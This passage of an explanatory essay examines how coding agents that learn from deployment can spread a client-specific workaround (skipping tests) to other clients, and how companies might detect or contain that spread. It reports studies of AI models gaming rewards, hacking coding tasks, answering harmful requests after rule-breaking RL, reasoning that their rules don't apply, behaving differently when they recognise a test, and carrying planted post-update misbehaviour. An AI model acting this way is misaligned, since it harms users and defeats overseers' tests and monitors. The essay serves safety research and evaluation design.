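The researchers then replaced the clean examples with other harmless data, keeping the bad ones at 20%.

| Data added to the bad examples | Misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7% |
| The model's own answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
| General instructions | 9.7% |
| Coding instructions | 8.8% |
| Science and logic questions | 7.6% |
| School maths problems | 6.0% |

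The closer the clean data was to the bad data in task and format, the more it tended to strengthen the effect. Dubiński and colleagues had earlier diluted insecure code with unrelated chat, so it was still possible that matching good examples would weaken the cue, but in this experiment those examples strengthened it.

Clarke and colleagues told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contain no German, but a model trained on another model's output can pick up its traits through such unrelated data if both started from the same weights. The researchers also had the same model, without the instruction, continue 100,000 lists for other users. A model trained on both sets answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training on Michael's lists alone never produced a German answer,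 even when it ran for the same number of steps.

The explanation is that the 5,000 lists leave open what the trait belongs to. It could go with the number task or with the name Michael, and the model favours the task, which then has little effect on ordinary conversation. The clean lists rule the task out. Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple regression model, in which the share of the trait that appears in conversations with the trigger is

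L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p is the number of bad examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that matches exactly. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to attribute the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 bad examples alone give about 3%. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises this to 76%, while adding the same number of unrelated ones leaves it at 3%.

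In a company's pool, Client A's sessions correspond to Michael's lists, and the other 999 clients' sessions correspond to the matching clean data. The pool should therefore help the model associate skipping tests with Client A. For a legitimate workaround, this is partly what the company wants. But the model may associate skipping tests with an incidental feature that other clients share, like the build tool in the earlier example. A prompt that resembled the inoculation prompt but never mentioned gaming the score raised the misalignment rate to about 10%, compared with 5% in the untrained model.

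The result also means that a company can't show that Client A's records are safe by training a test model on them alone. In the reward-hacking experiment, such a test would have found almost nothing.

When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from every list, bad and clean, the German disappeared in all nine settings they tried. So dilution can work when nothing distinguishes the bad examples, at least for a signal this faint. It can also work when there are few bad examples. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier research in which bad preference data failed to plant a general backdoor when it made up less than about 5% of the total, and their own effect needed at least about 500 bad examples alongside 100,000 clean lists. Their language models were small (four and eight billion parameters) and learned by imitation, so nobody knows how strong the effect is under RL on users' reactions. The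 German result also vanished when they used a simpler training algorithm. The 15.7% is the average of the highest rates that three runs reached during training, not the rate at the end.

Clarke and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, removing or standardising features that identify the source before mixing data from different sources. That could stop a harmful trait from going unnoticed because it appears only with one client's name. But when the trait is a legitimate workaround, such as skipping tests at Client A, the same step would delete the clues that limited the skipping to Client A. The model would then go back to skipping tests at some average rate for every client, unless each record stated the reason in words.

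## Detecting the spread and keeping a lesson local

A company that trains a model on its deployments needs to know after every update whether Client A's workaround has spread to clients where it does harm. Most safety testing was designed for models that don't change after release.

### Why a test result goes out of date

A developer normally trains a model, freezes its weights, tests it and releases it. The test results stay valid because users get the same weights that the testers had. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant that keeps learning from its users after release. Before release, it refuses to write malware. Some users then object to its refusals and say they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. Training on user satisfaction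 teaches the model that people who object usually have a good reason, so it starts to refuse less often even though nobody attacked it.

Cursor is in a better position because it runs each version of Composer through evaluation suites before deploying it, then keeps that version fixed for some hours. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues consider testing after every change ideal but infeasible for systems that adapt often and differently for each user. Monitoring has a similar weakness, because a monitor tuned on the released model's written reasoning may miss new kinds of failure once that reasoning has changed.

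*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proved that passing a test before an update also guarantees nothing about behaviour after it. In a scalar version of the argument, a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, where w₁ = a and w₂ = 1/a. The output is the same for every a, so no test of outputs can reveal a. But one small training step changes the product w₁w₂ by an amount proportional to a² + 1/a². This sum is 2 when a = 1 and about 100 when a = 10, so the same step changes the second network's answers about fifty times as much as the first's.

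Bakman and colleagues then built language models with this property. They trained each model to behave well at first but misbehave after a single step of training on harmless data. The models passed standard tests of privacy, honesty and resistance to jailbreaks, then failed them after that step. The researchers deliberately made these models fragile, and how often ordinary training produces anything similar is unknown. Still, the proof is a good reason to test each new version instead of relying on its predecessor's results.

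### A test set for the skipped test suite

A regression suite for coding skill would probably miss Client A's workaround, because an agent that skips the tests and happens to write correct code gets full marks and finishes sooner. The company can fix this by reading the command log and counting how often the agent ran the tests. In some tasks, it can also plant bugs that only the test suite would reveal, so that skipping the tests lowers the score.

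The tasks themselves have to cover the different ways in which the lesson could go wrong.

| Test | Example | Correct behaviour | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, no later check | A routine code change at a client without a release system | Runs the tests | Skipping has become an unconditional habit |
| Other tasks at Client A | A change to Client A's customer database | Makes the backup | The model treats Client A as a place where safeguards are optional |
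| Unrelated safeguards elsewhere | A payment that needs a second person's approval, at another client | Waits for approval | A broad disposition |
| Prompts that resemble Client A's | A context file in similar words, whose release system only publishes the software | Runs the tests | The model has tied skipping to the wording and missed the reason |
| The legitimate exception | Client A, and a new client with the same kind of release system | Skips the tests | The model has lost the workaround, or knows only Client A's name |

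The prompts that resemble Client A's are the hardest to write, because the prompts a model treats as similar can differ from those a reader would. Kwon and colleagues' finding suggests choosing them by how closely the model's internal state matches its state during Client A's sessions. Real sessions replayed with one fact changed would make better tests than invented ones, since a model may learn to recognise an evaluation and behave more cautiously in it. The company should also keep the test sessions out of its training data, or the model could learn to pass the tests without becoming any safer.

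Small changes take many runs to detect. For an 80% chance of noticing that a rate has risen from p₁ to p₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each version needs about

n = 6.2 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

runs. A rise in skipped backups from 1% to 2% takes about 1,800 runs of each version, for that one test.

### Tracking traits that nobody rewarded

A company that compares each checkpoint only with the previous one can miss a steady drift. In the earlier example, the odds of skipping grew by 1% with every update. One update raises a 5% skip rate to about 5.05%, and detecting that change would take some 2.6 million runs of each version. After 100 updates, the rate is about 12.5%, and about 175 runs of each version are enough to detect the difference. A company should therefore keep one old checkpoint as a fixed baseline and compare every new version with it.

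The list of traits should include some that are not part of the reward, such as refusals, clarifying questions and skipped backups. A list written in advance will always have gaps. OpenAI, for example, could count uses of the word "goblin" only after someone thought to look for it.

A general measure of drift can cover some of those gaps. *Thomson* (2026), on adapting frontier models for "sovereign AI", measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the adapted and original models' outputs on a fixed set of prompts. It also measures how often the adapted model misbehaves on held-out questions, and keeps the training settings that no other setting beats on both measures.

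The average divergence can hide a rare but serious change. Suppose the chance of skipping a backup rises from 1% to 5%. The divergence at that decision is about 0.025. If only one prompt in a hundred involves the decision, this adds 0.00025 to the average, which would be hard to distinguish from the effect of harmless changes in wording, so a company needs the specific tests as well.

### Losing control over what a model generalises

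*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* explains why such problems could become harder to prevent. In ordinary training, the developer chooses the tasks, so it can remove those that reward bad behaviour and include enough that teach good behaviour. An agent that learns mostly on the job gets its tasks from clients, and nobody selects them with safety in mind. The essay treats learning on the job as further training to do well at whatever job the agent has, so the agent should drift towards traits that help it score well at such jobs. It compares this with people who become less honest about their time because their employer rewards billable hours.

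Developers usually do safety training last, so any learning from deployment comes after it and can undo part of it.

How serious this is depends on the kind of update. An update process is bounded if the model can't drift arbitrarily far from the version the company tested. An update is readable if a person can see what the model has learned, as with a text file. An update can also affect one copy of the model or be shared by many. According to the essay, the risks are much worse when updates are unbounded and unreadable, and worse still when many copies share unreadable memories.

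By these criteria, a line in Client A's context file is the safest kind of update. Composer's updates are shared and unreadable, and Cursor's evaluations are the main published limit on how far they can change the model. According to the essay, companies are somewhat unlikely to release agents with unbounded, opaque updates to the general public. Composer is a partial exception at most, because Cursor trains it on user interactions in batches and checks each version before releasing it.

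But the essay suggests that character training, which teaches a model to behave as a consistent character with stated principles, may become strong enough to survive a great deal of later training.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this on gpt-oss-20b, a small open reasoning model from OpenAI. They wrote constitutions with five rules, including avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They trained the model to follow them using synthetic documents, example answers and RL with a judge that scored how well the model followed the rules. Then they applied RL that rewarded breaking the rules.

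In one experiment, the reward favoured answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers to these requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The character-trained models had reached 60% by then but caught up after 120 steps. This delay didn't depend on the rule against harm, since a model trained without that rule had a similar delay.

Some effects of character training persisted through RL. After learning to hack coding tasks, the trained models still cheated less than the original model on short written tasks unlike those in the RL. The models rewarded for harmful answers lied barely more than before on an honesty test. Character training may therefore help prevent a broad disposition to misbehave while doing little to stop the specific habit that earns reward.

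Character training also had a troubling side effect. In 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models first reasoned that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the original model after the same RL. An agent with good principles about testing might similarly persuade itself that some later system will run the tests. These experiments used a small model and rewarded rule-breaking far more directly than clients would, so they are a harsh test of the counterpoint.

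### Keeping the lesson as text

The most direct way to keep a lesson local is to write it down and leave the model's weights unchanged. *Learning on the Job* (2026) does this by distilling feedback on each task into short written insights, storing them, and retrieving them when they are relevant to a later task. One reason it gives for avoiding weight updates is that each would need a new round of evaluation and safety checks.

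Storing a lesson as text in a model's memory, rather than in its weights, saves less work than it seems to, because text also changes behaviour. Shao and colleagues found that notes on fixing bugs made a coding agent refuse fewer harmful requests. A company should therefore test a new memory as it would test new weights.

Storing lessons as text lets a company test them one at a time. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) freezes an agent's memory partway through a series of tasks, then runs later tasks with the complete memory and with a single entry removed, repeating each comparison five times. In one series of 40 database tasks, the database's structure changes after the twentieth, so the test can show whether entries are harmful under the new structure. Client A's entry would need the same test if the firm replaced its release system. If an entry turns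 out to be harmful, someone can delete it.

The best-tested method for keeping written lessons from spreading too far comes from *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, May 2026). The paper describes a system that improves a guardrail, a separate model that allows or refuses each action an agent proposes. The system learns from users' reports of some of the guardrail's mistakes, without changing the guardrail's weights.

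1. A language model turns each reported mistake into a broad written rule, and the system merges rules that overlap.
2. Where similar cases have different correct answers, the system adds narrower local rules for both sides of the boundary.
3. For each broad rule, it counts the later cases that support it (s) and contradict it (c).
4. When a new case arrives, it retrieves the relevant rules but uses a broad one only if its confidence is high enough. Local rules go to the guardrail with their counts and need not pass this test.
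5. After each round, it rebuilds the rules from all the reports so far, because a new report can show that an old rule was too broad.

Confidence is a cautious estimate of how often the rule is right. It is the lower δ-quantile of a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution, which describes the rule's likely true accuracy given the counts. If δ is 10%, for example, a rule with one supporting case and no contradictions has a confidence of 0.32, while a rule with twenty supporting cases and no contradictions has 0.90. Both rules have been right every time, but the system would trust only the second.

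Kim and colleagues simulated several days of use on three benchmarks, two about privacy and one about harmful actions by agents. The table gives average F1 scores on the final day with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite as the guardrail. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong refusals and wrong permissions.

| Method | All reports correct | 20% of reports wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.818 | 0.818 |
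| Retrieves similar past cases (Synapse) | 0.891 | 0.863 |
| Broad rules only (ReasoningBank) | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| LiSA without the confidence test | 0.959 | 0.854 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 |

Without the local rules, LiSA scored 0.931 on correct reports, so those rules account for most of its lead when users report accurately. The confidence test protects LiSA against inaccurate reports.

Kim and colleagues also derive a limit on how much local rules can help. If one broad rule covers a group of cases, local rules can correct at most the share of cases where the broad rule is wrong. In the pool of 1,000 clients, "always run the tests" is wrong at 50, so local rules could improve at most 5% of decisions, but that 5% includes every decision about testing at those 50 clients.

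LiSA draws its boundaries by similarity of meaning, which works well only when someone has written down the reason for a workaround. It also depends on users reporting mistakes, and nobody reports a skipped test suite until something breaks. The experiments simulated both the deployment and the user reports.

Text memory may also leave the agent bad at applying a lesson, even if it keeps the lesson local. The small model that had to follow complicated client rules learned them far better from training than from examples in its prompt.

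### Weights for a single organisation

A company could instead train a separate set of weights for each client. It would normally do this with a low-rank adapter, a small add-on to a model that otherwise stays frozen. For a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, the adapter has 65,536 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in W. The company can load Client A's adapter for Client A's sessions only, so other clients never run the weights that learned to skip the tests.

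*Learning through Discernment* (2026) tested a small version of this. Its agent is a personal assistant for one simulated user, built on a Qwen3 model with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. The agent attempts 30 new tasks a day, a judge selects which attempts become lessons, and the adapter is trained on them overnight. The experiments compare five judges, because the selection of lessons largely determines whether such an agent improves or gets worse. If the judge at Client A checked only whether the work was finished, training the adapter could still lead the agent to neglect backups there.

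An adapter trained on one version of a model can sometimes work on another. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained adapters on synthetic text about a set of principles, using a base model that had learned only to predict text. They then moved the adapters to the finished version of the same model without further training. The adapters made the model better at resisting jailbreaks, especially in long conversations. Operators could also adjust the adapters' strength, though more resistance meant less willingness to answer harmless requests. This suggests that a company could load a shared adapter for character alongside one for each client, but the combination is untested.

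Separate weights have three drawbacks that a company would notice quickly. One client may not produce enough data for the large batches that Jackson and colleagues rely on. Each client's weights also need their own tests, so with 1,000 clients and 1,800 runs for each of the five tests in the table, one round of updates would need nine million runs. Finally, whatever Client A's adapter learns about debugging or a new programming library would not reach other clients.

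### Filtering what goes into shared weights

If the lessons do go into shared weights, the company can remove risky records first. A filter for skipped tests is fairly easy to build, because the log lists the commands the agent ran. If the filter finds 95% of the 50,000 sessions with skipped tests, the other 2,500 remain in a pool of 952,500 sessions, and a model that imitates this pool skips the tests about 0.26% of the time. The number of unprotected skips per million sessions then falls from 47,500 to about 2,500.

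Under RL, even that remainder can grow if it earns reward, as Zhang's planted behaviour did. A company that filters its records therefore also has to make sure its reward doesn't favour the shortcut.

The filter also discards whatever else the agent did well in those sessions, and the agent stops using the workaround for the 50 clients whose release systems run the tests unless their prompts ask for it. Keeping each session and adding the reason for the workaround to its prompt, as in inoculation prompting, would let the model learn from the rest of the session.

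A filter can also remove only what someone knows to look for. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) addresses the harder problem of records that all look harmless but still weaken the model's safety training. Its method selects samples by their gradients, the changes to the weights that each would cause, rather than by their content.

### Repeating the character training

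*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that, in a cycle like Cursor's, a model could get a small amount of character training each day before the company releases the new version. Cursor's account of its own cycle doesn't include this step. Some related experiments suggest how well it might work.

In their second experiment, the most relevant one here, Khursheed and colleagues mixed character training into the RL that was rewarding bad behaviour. On some of the prompts, they rewarded the model for following its constitution. This slowed the change but didn't stop it, and the character-trained models still gave harmful answers to 65% of the rewritten requests after 120 steps. It made no difference to reward hacking in code. The reward for hacking stayed in place throughout, which suggests that mixing in character training can't make up for a reward that keeps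 reinforcing shortcuts.

Repetition looks more promising when the later training is harmless and only wears the character away. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a model that has lost some of its safety behaviour relearns it from safety data much faster than it first learned it. Short daily sessions might then be enough. Recovery is often incomplete, though. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) compared several ways of misaligning and realigning models. Realignment partly reversed the damage but often made the models slightly less useful, and most realignment methods had little effect on Gemma 2 after most kinds of misalignment.

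Frequent character training could also weaken legitimate exceptions. If the daily examples always show an agent running its tests, Client A's agent might go back to running the slow suite. This is a realistic risk, because Jagadeesh and colleagues' model became more cautious with ordinary requests after similar training.

### Proposals without results

Several other ideas are still proposals. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a deployed model may drift from the version that evaluators tested, and automatically re-evaluating it when it crosses the limit. It also suggests logging what the model learns from each update, and designing the model so that the parts that hold safety behaviour are separate from the parts that learn. Of these, logs would help Client A most, because an investigator could trace a skipped backup to the sessions where the model learned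 to skip backups.

Pacchiardi and colleagues would test how an agent changes over time as well as how it behaves on one day. Before release, a company would run the agent through many simulated sessions with realistic or hostile users and record how it behaved by the end. It would then train a monitor on those records to forecast how the deployed agent will change. In the Client A case, the company could simulate a year of clients with release systems and see whether the agent starts skipping tests elsewhere. But small differences in early experience may lead to very different outcomes, which would make both the simulation and the forecast unreliable.

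*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* proposes withholding the weight update whenever a monitor rejects the agent's output. This would work well for outright misconduct but less well for a workaround, because the monitor would approve of skipping tests at Client A, where that is fine.

### When a workaround should become general

Some checks are useless everywhere, such as a test suite that repeats what the programming tools already verify, or a required approval from someone who never reads the request. If the company keeps the lesson local, each of its 1,000 clients has to discover separately that the check is useless, and most will keep using it.

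Client A's experience can't show whether the tests are useless elsewhere, because its release system would catch the bugs anyway. Forty clients with release systems would be no better as evidence. A rule with forty successes would look very reliable under LiSA's confidence test, even though all forty came from clients whose release systems make skipping the tests safe.

A company could find out how often the check is needed by running it at a random sample of clients without a release system and counting the faults that only this check catches. If it catches none in 3,000 runs, the company can be 95% confident that it catches fewer than one per 1,000 runs. Whether that justifies dropping the check depends on how much harm a missed fault would do, since losing a customer database is much worse than a broken button.

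Such a count would not settle the matter for the clinician's exception, because someone would still have to decide how to weigh the safety of the rare person who might overdose against everyone else's convenience.
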